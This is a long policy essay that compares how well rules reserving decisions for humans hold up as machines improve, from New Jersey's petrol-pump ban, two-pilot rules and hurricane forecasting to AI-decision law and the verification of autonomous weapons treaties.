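New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. Legislators in both states cited safety. The findings in the New Jersey Legislature's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) mention fire, toxic fumes and the burden on disabled drivers. *Jersey Strong…but not strong enough to pump gas*, from the free-market think tank R Street, instead traces New Jersey's ban to a price-fixing scheme. Drivers in the other 48 states have pumped their own petrol for decades, so the safety argument is now weak.

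Oregon gave up its rule that attendants must pump fuel in steps. A 2015 law allowed self-service at night in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, and a 2017 law removed the time limit in small eastern counties (Reiley 2023, *HB 2426 A Staff Measure Summary*). The state fire marshal also lifted the ban temporarily in 2020, 2021 and 2022 (Oregon Catalyst, *Rep. Boshart Davis*). Station owners told legislators that they could not find enough attendants. In August 2023 the governor signed a law that lets stations offer self-service at up to half their pumps, at the same price. It passed 47 to 10 in the House and 16 to 9 in the Senate, although a union predicted job losses (Selsky 2023, *‘It’s about time’*).

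New Jersey's stations were short of staff too. The station owners' association had opposed self-service for three decades before it changed sides, according to WHYY's *Sweeney clashes with lobbyists on self-service gas pumps in NJ*. State Senate President Steve Sweeney refused to hold a vote because he feared for attendants' jobs, and the proposal failed in 2015. Lower house Speaker Craig Coughlin has since ruled out a vote while he is Speaker, as Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push* reports. Supporters of self-service still introduced a bill in January, which is recorded in LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S1047* (2026).

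The ban costs drivers little. Melo (2024), in *Self-service bans and gasoline prices*, used Oregon's 2018 rule change to measure the ban's effect on prices. According to his summary for the Cato Institute, petrol became 4.4 cents a gallon cheaper where stations could offer self-service. That would save an average American driver, who buys 656 gallons a year, about $29 annually. Melo expects a larger effect in New Jersey, where wages are higher than in rural Oregon.

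The clearest difference between the two states is public opinion. Fairleigh Dickinson University's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026) found that 64% of New Jersey voters supported the ban and 24% opposed it, almost exactly as in 2012. In Oregon, the bill's sponsor said that over two-thirds of people wanted a choice. Support there may have been weaker, since The Chronicle reports only a "narrow majority" in favour among the 5,000 people who wrote to the governor. The polls also aren't quite comparable, because it is easier to favour having a choice than to oppose an existing rule. And Oregon's drivers had spent several years getting used to exceptions, which may have changed their minds. Opinion still seems to matter in New Jersey. Scott's *Self-serve gas bill is dead in NJ, for now* reports that the current Senate president, Nicholas Scutari, has said he would reconsider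 if it shifted.

New Jersey still bans self-service gas, and station attendants there do the whole job themselves. But the job takes so little judgment that the ban's survival is better evidence about protecting work than about protecting decisions.

### The second pilot

EU rules require at least two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The rules set the number of pilots, but not which decisions they must make. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, and perhaps eventually to have only one pilot for the whole flight. More than 40 countries have asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to help make single-pilot flying possible, according to FLYING Magazine's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions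 Say*.

The EU's aviation regulator commissioned a study of the first idea. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used simulator experiments, a survey and earlier research to compare normal flights with flights on which one pilot is alone for two hours or more. They found several jobs that current equipment can't take over from the second pilot.

A second pilot can notice that the other is ill. A simulation study suggested that this takes about 90 seconds on average, and that a colleague can spot signs such as sweating or illogical inputs. Sensors were less accurate, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. A second pilot can also check decisions. In one experiment, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot came back and they worked through the choice together.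 A sleeping pilot is a poor reserve, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. Toilet breaks are also a problem for a lone pilot, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average.

EASA, the regulator, concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits, which is weaker than finding that one pilot is less safe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, and some of the experiments had few participants. The burden of proof protected the second pilot, because whoever wants to remove a pilot has to show that the flight will be as safe without one. Once a machine met that standard, the second pilot could be removed. EASA is now concentrating on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews, and says that experience with it might one day support new ways of operating. *EASA Prepares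 for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit.

Pilots' unions give themselves much of the credit for keeping two pilots in the cockpit. Francis (2025), writing in *RCO Update* for the American union ALPA, describes a campaign that began in June 2023 and produced letters of support from 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators. At ICAO's 2025 assembly, supporters of smaller crews did not submit a proposal. The union's account doesn't show how much of this was due to its lobbying and how much to the EASA study. Lobbying alone would probably not have been enough. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well, and ALPA fought to keep a third crew member until a presidential task force decided in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely.

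The pressure to let one pilot sleep during flights has also been weaker than it looks. Rutten and colleagues expected the change to bring little economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours.

One recent change favored the unions' position. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets with one pilot, citing safety and "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption was 40 years old and covered roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). An exception to a reservation can therefore end after decades, at least when its users break its terms.

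Autopilots do most of the steering on a long flight, but the diversion experiment suggests that a second pilot's judgment can still change what happens when something goes wrong.

### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center issue the country's official hurricane forecasts. Software has helped them for decades, but no single model consistently beat them until recently. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 Google DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official forecast over nearly every period, for both a storm's path and its strength. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's path forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones at five days, and its strength forecasts were roughly as good, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*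 (2026).

In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, who runs the center's forecasting operations, told AFP that it began using AI models in June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's to some of the blends of models that its specialists consult. Brown thinks that the specialist "becomes more important than ever", partly because an algorithm does not use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure. Such data are like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a fact the formula doesn't have. This is a good argument for relying on specialists over the next few hours, but it is less convincing for day five, where the model's lead is largest even though the specialists have the extra data.

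Forecasters also keep the forecast steady. A model may shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every six hours, but an official who has ordered an evacuation can't reverse the order that often. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall but jumped around, while the official forecast moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. But a short program could smooth a model's output, for example by averaging its last few runs, so steadiness may not need a human for long.

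This reservation has survived in the sense that human judgment still changes outcomes. The specialists' forecasts of a storm's path are worse than DeepMind's, so they aren't merely passing on its answer. The arrangement is not very secure, though. It seems to depend on the center's own practice, and Google publishes its forecasts online. If a governor began ordering evacuations based on Google's map, it would displace the official forecast without any change in the rules.

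### Chess without engines

Chess engines have been stronger than the best players since around the turn of the century, and tournaments still forbid players to consult them. The game's rating system shows how large the gap is. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The best chess engine is plausibly rated about 700 points above the world champion. If so, the champion could expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games against it. Human chess has still grown. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in 2022, while few people watch engines play each other.

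The main threat to human-only chess is cheating. In 2019 organisers in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament. Tournaments now scan players for devices, and chess websites compare players' moves with an engine's. A player who gets help only once or twice in a game is hard to catch, particularly online. Players, organisers and sponsors have a reason to keep looking for cheats, because few people would pay to watch somebody relay a computer's moves.

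Even honest players repeat some moves that an engine found. They prepare with engines and may play their first 15 or 20 moves from memory, then work out the rest themselves.

Chess is a counterexample, though a weak one, to the claim that humans cannot keep any decision that AI makes better. Players still choose their own moves in human tournaments, but nobody's health or savings depend on the quality of those moves. Teams of humans and engines also made better moves than unaided humans, and the public mostly ignored them.

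### Juries and elections

The pressure on juries has come from cheaper human procedures, since nobody has offered the courts a machine to replace jurors. England largely stopped using juries in civil cases during the twentieth century. In December 2025 the British government proposed removing them from criminal cases in England and Wales that were likely to bring a sentence of three years or less, because tens of thousands of cases were waiting for trial. In the United States, where the constitution guarantees a jury in serious criminal cases, most defendants plead guilty, often in return for a lighter sentence. About 2% of federal criminal defendants went to trial in 2022.

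This is displacement because prosecutors and defence lawyers settle most cases without a jury, even though the right to one is intact and jurors still decide the cases they hear. Lawyers and civil liberties groups have had some success defending the jury in public arguments about abolishing it, but they have found it much harder to stop bargains that both sides in a case want.

Elections have lasted better as a decision reserved for humans, since no one has seriously proposed that a machine should choose a government. They usually fail through nominal compliance, in which people still vote but don't make the choice themselves. Soviet voters went to the polls regularly and approved the only candidate by margins of around 99%. A voter in a free country who asks a chatbot whom to support and follows its answer is also complying only nominally, and because the ballot is secret, nobody can tell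 how many voters do this.

### Comparing the cases

The table adds two failures from earlier sections, the specialists of the New York Stock Exchange and tennis line judges.

| Case | Can rivals outside the rule take the business? | Does an organised group gain from the rule? | Is a breach easy to see? | Do people value the human's part? | What does the rule give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey petrol (kept) | Hardly | Yes, attendants | Yes | Yes, most voters | A few cents a gallon |
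| Oregon petrol (repealed) | Hardly | Yes, attendants | Yes | Less | A few cents a gallon |
| Two pilots (kept) | No, while regulators agree | Yes, pilots | Usually | Mainly for safety | Pay; no proven loss of safety |
| Hurricane forecasts (kept) | Yes, except official warnings | Weakly | No | Partly | Up to 30% at five days |
| Human-only chess (kept) | No | Yes, players and organisers | In a hall, mostly | Yes | Better moves |
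| Juries (kept for fewer cases) | Yes, plea bargains | Yes, defence lawyers | Yes | Partly | Time and money; accuracy unknown |
| Elections (kept) | No | Yes, parties | Cancellation, yes; fraud, less so | Yes | Money |
| Exchange specialists (lost) | Yes, after 2005 | Yes, specialists | Yes | No | About ten seconds a trade |
| Line judges (lost at most events) | No | Weakly | Yes | No | Visibly wrong calls |

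The main difference between the reservations that lasted and those that failed is whether people valued having a human do the job. In five of the cases (both petrol rules, chess, share trading and line calls), another method could clearly do the whole job. Humans kept it at New Jersey's petrol stations and in chess, where the public wanted a person to do it, and lost it in the other three. Both attitudes appear in tennis, where spectators come to watch people play but don't much mind whether a person calls the lines.

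The second pilot and the hurricane forecaster, by contrast, have kept their jobs because nobody has yet shown that a machine can do everything they do. Both jobs look less secure than human chess, because passengers want to arrive and people in coastal towns want to know where the storm will go, and neither group cares much whether a human does the work.

Reservations are also less likely to last when they face outside rivals. The specialists lost most of their business, and juries most of their cases, once people could go elsewhere. But a lack of rivals doesn't guarantee that a reservation will last. Oregon's stations and the tennis tournaments faced almost no rivals and changed anyway.

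Reservations seem to last longer when organised groups defend them. Attendants, pilots and specialists all had something to lose, but their records are mixed. Defenders do best when one official can block a vote, as in New Jersey, or when the other side must prove its case. The visibility of breaches hardly distinguishes the reservations that lasted from those that failed, because the failures in the table came from changing the rule openly. Visibility should matter more when people might comply in name only, as with a loan officer's signature. The amount given up matters less than one might expect, since the two petrol bans cost drivers similar sums and only one survived.

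These conclusions are tentative. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so some pattern will nearly always fit nine cases, and several of the entries are matters of judgment. Hindsight also shaped the list. In 2014, Oregon's ban was 63 years old and line judges worked at every major tennis tournament, so both would have counted as survivors. DeepMind has led the forecasters for only two seasons, and no machine has been in a position to beat a jury or a second pilot. Chess is the only survivor in which humans have kept making the decisions for decades while machines were clearly better at them.

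Lending has little in common with chess. A borrower wants money on good terms, lenders abroad can offer those terms, and a loan officer who signs without reading looks just like one who reads. Medicine is harder to place, because patients want both a cure and a person who takes responsibility for them. A hospital might provide such a person without letting them make the decisions.

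## Whether statutes and constitutions can hold a reservation in place

The public is unlikely to defend loan officers the way New Jersey's voters defend petrol attendants, so a legislature that wants people to keep making lending decisions has to rely on law. It can pass an ordinary statute and hope that later legislatures keep it, or it can entrench the rule to make it harder to repeal. The last premise of the argument that such reservations won't survive is that no legal form is strong enough to preserve them.

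Entrenching a reservation makes it harder to repeal, but doesn't give a reviewer more than 90 seconds per file or stop borrowers from going to a lender abroad.

### Four legal forms

Agency policy is the easiest kind of reservation to change, because the agency can rewrite it alone. Examples are the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the NIH's ban on AI in grant review. A statute lasts until a legislative majority changes it. When a constitutional court derives a rule from the constitution, an ordinary majority can't remove it, though the court can overrule itself. Constitutional text is usually the hardest to change. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. Germany's constitution puts a few principles, including human dignity, beyond amendment.

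| Legal form | Does it block repeal? | Does it block nominal compliance? | Does it block displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | Hardly | It can, through detailed rules and inspections | Only among bodies the agency controls |
| Statute | Until a majority changes its mind | It can, if someone enforces a test of real review | Within the country |
| Constitutional court doctrine | Against ordinary majorities | Case by case, when somebody sues | Rarely |
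| Constitutional text | Strongly | Only through courts or further legislation | Rarely |

The legal forms that best prevent repeal, such as constitutions, are poorly suited to preventing nominal compliance, such as officers signing without reading. To prevent that, a rule has to address caseloads, what the officer sees first and who inspects the records. Agencies can write such details and revise them every year, but constitutions seldom contain them. Many constitutional rights also bind only the state, so a constitutional right to a human decision might cover a welfare office but not private banks.

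Courts have begun to set rules for automated decisions. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that public authorities may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control and validation. Colombia's Constitutional Court held in 2024 that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. It let the judgment under review stand because the judge had decided the case before he consulted ChatGPT. The order of events is a useful test of who decided, but a court can apply it only if somebody brings a case and the judge is honest about that order.

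### Civil juries with and without a constitution

England and the United States offer a rough test of entrenchment, because both once reserved many civil disputes for juries. In England, ordinary law governed the matter. A 1933 Act let judges refuse a jury in most cases, and civil juries have largely disappeared. In the United States, the Seventh Amendment, adopted in 1791, still protects the right to a jury in many federal civil cases. Yet the legal scholar Marc Galanter found that jury trials ended 5.5% of federal civil cases in 1962 and only 1.2% in 2002. Most cases settle or end with a judge's ruling, and many consumer and employment contracts require private arbitration.

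Because of the Seventh Amendment, an American with a suitable civil claim can often still insist on a jury, but the amendment did not keep civil jury trials in common use.

### Britain replaces its ban

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the general restriction on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with new provisions that came fully into force on 5 February 2026, less than eight years after the restriction first applied.

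The prohibition now mainly covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, and it has exceptions. For most other significant decisions, an organisation may let a machine decide alone if it tells the person affected, hears their objections, and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. For these decisions, a right to human review afterwards has replaced the ban. The law firm Shoosmiths thinks the duty to explain automated decisions clearly may still deter some organisations from using the new freedom.

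The Act is stricter about nominal compliance than the text it replaced. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature doesn't take it outside the rules. But whether a decision is solely automated matters less once most such decisions are lawful. Ministers can also declare by regulation whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to require 20 minutes of human review per file, or to accept 90 seconds as enough. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, but they very rarely reject any.

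The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have intervened but never read the file would seem to satisfy this test, so this part of the Act comes close to allowing human involvement in name only.

The data protection regulator is still working out what the general rules require, and opened a consultation on guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The British change shows how easily a parliamentary majority can narrow a reservation. It is weaker evidence that legislatures repeal reservations because machines decide better, since the Act doesn't require the machine to decide better than a person.

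### The EU changes one law quickly and the other slowly

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act, including one to the exception in the GDPR's Article 22 for decisions "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, a bank with capable loan officers can't call automation necessary. To rule out that reading, the Commission proposed explaining that an organisation could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes this explanation among passages marked up for negotiation. The change would extend the exception to many more contracts, in effect repealing part of the reservation while leaving its main sentence in place.

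The member states appear to have resisted the changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the changes seemed to have gone from their February draft. EDRi credits objections from campaigners, academics and data protection authorities, though as a campaigner it has a stake in that explanation. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* doesn't list Article 22 among the main changes, and says talks must wait until the European Parliament settles its own position. Members of the Parliament have proposed many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 of those on privacy. Article 22 therefore remains in force, but the Parliament could still reopen the question.

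By contrast, the EU postponed the AI Act's human oversight rules by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's annex, before anyone had to obey them. These rules, set out in Article 14, were due to start in August 2026 for many uses, along with the Act's other rules on high-risk systems. Because of that deadline, the EU separated the AI Act proposals from the rest (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and the European Parliament announced its approval in June (*AI Act*, 2026).

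The AI Act's deadline probably explains why the two amendments moved at different speeds. The formal difficulty was the same, since both laws are EU regulations and both amendments had to pass through the same institutions. But delay keeps the existing rule in Article 22 in force, while delay on the AI Act would have brought in new duties that many companies weren't ready for. A reservation already in force therefore has an advantage over one that has yet to take effect.

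### Prescriptions in Utah

A state can also narrow a reservation by experiment. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

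The physician therefore reviews the AI's prescriptions before they take effect for the first 100 patients, and afterward for later patients. This order is sensible, as is starting with acne creams. But an AI that made a serious mistake with 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of making none among the first 100. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the same reasoning rules out error rates above about 0.6%, which may be low enough for acne cream but not for a blood thinner.

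If the pilot goes well, the company can cite the results when it asks to add drugs to the list. Each extension would rest on better evidence than the last, and the legislature might never vote directly on whether only people should prescribe. A constitutional rule would force that vote, which is an argument for entrenchment even if the vote goes against the doctors.

### New reservations in California and Illinois

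Legislatures are also creating reservations. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Signing off refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could hardly satisfy that requirement. Insurers may still approve care automatically, so human review of harmful decisions doesn't slow down helpful ones.

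However, the law applies to only some patients. Federal law largely exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules, and more than 60% of Americans with health coverage through work are in such plans. An amendment to California's constitution would have the same gap, because federal law would override it too.

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law can stop a company from advertising an AI therapist, but it does much less to stop someone from talking to a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce. Making the ban permanent wouldn't lead that person to see a human therapist, though cheaper therapy might.

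### What a constitution could contain

Greece is considering a constitutional clause stating that AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", as translated in The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026). The clause also mentions reducing AI's risks and realising its benefits. Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports that on 16 September 161 members of parliament voted for the clause, 95 voted against and 37 declined to take a position. With 180 of the 300 votes, it would have had an easier path in the next parliament, but it now needs 180 votes there.

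The clause does not reserve any decision for humans. A government could automate every welfare decision and argue that this served the prosperity of society. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in To Vima that vague references to AI would be "hollow symbolism". He wants the constitution to keep human judgment decisive in "life-altering decisions" and to make officials answerable for automated ones. That would reserve some decisions for humans, although courts would have to settle which decisions are life-altering and whether human judgment is decisive when an official agrees with the machine 99% of the time.

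Courts can still give vague constitutional language legal force. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and to protect brain activity. Two years later, its Supreme Court relied partly on that amendment when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. A Greek court might one day read a right to a human decision into the proposed clause, but the drafters would have left that choice to the judges.

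Older constitutions contain stronger reservations, though they never mention machines. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and the US Constitution requires the president to be a citizen at least 35 years old. Software couldn't become a judge or president under these provisions without an amendment or a very strained interpretation. But neither text prevents a judge or president from signing whatever a machine drafts.

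### Whether it is wise to entrench

The usual argument for entrenchment is that a society can foresee pressure and bind itself in advance. Suppose each new parliament has a 20% chance of containing a majority for repeal, independently of the others. An ordinary statute then has a 33% chance of surviving five parliaments. If repeal requires majorities in two successive parliaments, the chance rises to 87%.

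Entrenchment works well against a passing mood, such as panic over a backlog of cases, but poorly against lasting pressure. If repeal requires a majority in two successive parliaments, and each parliament has an 80% chance of containing one, the entrenched rule has only a 6% chance of surviving five parliaments. Competition from ever-better machines is a lasting pressure, so entrenchment is more likely to delay repeal than to prevent it.

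If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose influence as institutions stop needing them, a later generation may be unable to pass the protections it wants, which is an argument for acting soon. But a constitution relies on officials to enforce it, and protects people much less once machines have replaced the judges and soldiers. This favours entrenching human control over the offices that enforce all the other rules, and leaving decisions about loans and acne cream to ordinary law.

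The case against entrenchment is strongest where mistakes cause deaths. Suppose a constitution reserves diagnosis for doctors when using a machine instead would prevent 500 deaths a year. If parliament could change a statute in one year but an amendment takes ten, entrenchment would result in 4,500 more deaths. Drafters also know little about the machines they are regulating. The Seventh Amendment still guarantees a jury in disputes over more than $20, which was worth far more in 1791. Greece's constitution forbids a new revision for five years after the last one, so even an obvious mistake about AI could not be corrected until then.

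A rule that people can't repeal also gives them more reason to evade it. The United States banned the sale of alcoholic drinks by constitutional amendment from 1920. Doctors wrote millions of prescriptions for medicinal whiskey, which was nominal compliance, and smugglers and illegal bars supplied many other drinkers, which was displacement. The country repealed the amendment in 1933. The public will probably never want automated lending as much as it wanted alcohol, but a business that can save millions by evading a rule may be just as persistent.

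### Designs between a statute and a constitution

A legislature could require a supermajority to repeal a reservation, but the requirement holds only if a higher law prevents the legislature from going around it. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, an ordinary statute, generally required two-thirds of the House of Commons to call an early election. In October 2019 the government failed to get two-thirds, and the next day the Commons passed a short bill to hold an early election, which needed only a simple majority.

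Expiry clauses force a legislature to look at the evidence again, but their effect depends on what expires. If the reservation expires, its opponents only have to block renewal. The US ban on certain assault weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. If an exemption for AI expires instead, its supporters have to win a new vote, and inaction returns the decision to humans. Putting the expiry date on the exemption is better for a legislature that wants to experiment without unintentionally ending the reservation. This works only while enough people still know how to make the decision, and temporary exemptions can also get the public used to the change, as Oregon's may have done with self-service petrol.

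A law could automatically transfer a decision to AI once the AI has outperformed people by a set margin, and return it to people if the AI's results get worse. This suits decisions reserved for humans for the sake of accuracy, since the reservation would end when that reason no longer applied. It makes no sense for juries if their purpose is to restrain the government.

Measuring performance is hard. Suppose people make mistakes in 5% of cases and the machine in 4%. A trial would need about 6,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the mistakes are deaths, and the machine reduces them from one in 10,000 cases to one in 20,000, the trial would need about 470,000 cases in each group. A fair trigger would also require comparing the machine with people who are still in practice, on cases chosen by somebody independent of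 the vendor.

The remaining design, a duty to fund and train the human deciders, is the only one of the four aimed directly at nominal compliance. Public defence in the United States shows why the duty needs to be stated in numbers. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled in *Gideon v. Wainwright* that states must provide a lawyer for defendants who face serious charges and can't afford one. No state can repeal that right, but a state can provide the required lawyers and leave them almost no time to defend anyone. In 2009 the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers reported that part-time public defenders in New Orleans had, on average, about seven minutes for each minor case.

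Washington State's Supreme Court responded to similar problems in 2012 by limiting each full-time public defender to 150 serious criminal cases a year. A reservation could include the same kind of limit. If a loan officer needs 20 minutes per file and works 1,600 hours a year, she can decide at most 4,800 applications a year. An inspector can check that figure much more easily than whether her involvement was "meaningful". She could still sign without reading, but her employer would no longer save money by hurrying her.

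## Whether rival states can agree to keep decisions human

An army that requires a person to approve every strike has to consider whether its enemy will do the same, whereas Washington State can limit its public defenders' caseloads whatever its neighbours do. The army's own country's statutes and constitution don't bind the enemy. Only an agreement between the two sides could bind them both, and each would want to know that the other was keeping it.

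### A promise between two rivals

Suppose states A and B each choose whether people or machines decide when their weapons fire. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps humans | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| A automates | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

*T* is a state's payoff if it automates and its rival doesn't. Both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation, perhaps because two automated forces could start a war by accident.

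If *T* is 4, A does better by automating, whether B abstains (4 rather than 3) or automates (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both automate and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by breaking a promise to abstain, so neither can rely on the other's promise alone, and the agreement needs enforcement.

If *T* is 2, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will keep its promise if it trusts the other to do the same. If A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will keep decisions human, keeping them human is worth 3*q* to A and automating them is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). A therefore keeps decisions human only if *q* is above one half.

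Detection helps in both games. Suppose *T* is 4 and B discovers a breach with probability *p*, before A has gained anything from it, and automates in response. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is less than 3 when *p* is above one third. In general, *p* must exceed (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1). If automating alone is worth 10, inspectors have to catch more than 78% of breaches.

With *T* at 2, inspection only has to reassure each state that the other is complying. Suppose A is 40% confident that B has kept its decisions human, and inspectors who have a 50% chance of catching a breach find none. A's confidence rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%, which is enough for A to do the same. Mediocre inspection can therefore sustain an agreement when the weapon offers little advantage, but not when it offers a lot. Dafoe's account of rivalry, in which competition forces a technology on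 reluctant societies, corresponds to a high *T*.

### The same weapon with a different setting

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted objects, such as missile silos and tanks, but they can't tell by looking at a weapon whether a human has to approve its use. The Patriot air defense system, for example, uses the same radar, launcher and missiles in automatic mode as in semi-automatic mode. A drone that fires only with its operator's approval may need just a software update to fire without it, and an army could install that update the night before an attack.

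One way around this is to define autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, the chair of the UN expert talks in Geneva told delegates in September 2026 that their working definition depended on what a system "is capable of", whatever it was designed for. An inspector could then examine the weapon without needing to know how its owner uses it. But the definition seems to cover the Patriot missile system and the guns that defend ships, so no major navy would accept a ban on everything it includes. A treaty that permits such weapons under certain conditions has to regulate how people use them, so the inspector would again need to know which setting the crew chose.

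### What inspectors could check

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon record what its operator saw and ordered in every attack. The state would keep the recordings secret but give a treaty organisation a short digital fingerprint of each one. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state would hand over the recording, and inspectors could check whether it matched the fingerprint.

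A matching fingerprint shows that nobody altered the recording afterwards, but not that the recording was accurate to begin with or that the state recorded every attack. The state might also refuse to reveal what its sensors can see. And even an accurate recording might show an officer approving 60 targets at three seconds each, which is the kind of nominal compliance that inspectors would most need to rule out.

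Inspectors could look at hardware instead, since a drone without a powerful enough computer can't recognise a target. States do this in wartime without any treaty. Ukrainian military intelligence has taken apart downed Russian V2U drones and found a small commercial AI computer inside. The computer is good evidence of what the drone could do, but not of whether a person chose its target. Radio signals are also an unreliable sign, because a drone that transmits none may be choosing its own target, or an operator may be steering it through an optical fibre.

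Reading the software would be a more direct check, but Turkey told the Geneva talks that their report should not require states to share source code or training data. Even a state that let inspectors read its code could load different code after they left.

Some of these methods would probably expose an army that had automated on a large scale for years, because thousands of soldiers and contractors would know. They would be much less likely to detect a change in time if it were made in the first hour of a war, and war is when automating gives the greatest advantage.

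### Thirteen years in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties agreed to hold the talks in 2013.

From 2024 a group of government experts worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) comply with international law. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without a human and that someone can deactivate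 it in time, and they should take steps against automation bias.

The draft would not reserve the decision to fire for a human. It defined the weapons as ones that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention in those tasks, and it permitted them within limits that people set beforehand, as an Aegis captain does. It required more than Aegis's conditions for firing, since its limit on the number of attacks would force somebody to decide again once a weapon reached it. But it did not provide for outside inspection. States would investigate their own incidents, and the draft only encouraged them to share how they review new weapons.

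Some governments still found the wording too strong. At the last session the chair changed it to "control and human judgement". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that debate, Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase might suggest that humans keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation, since an air-defence crew may have only seconds to act.

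The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules, agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, humans must control the weapon's effects in each attack. This standard suits air defence, but it is harder to verify than human approval of every shot, because an inspector would have to judge what the commander could reasonably have foreseen.

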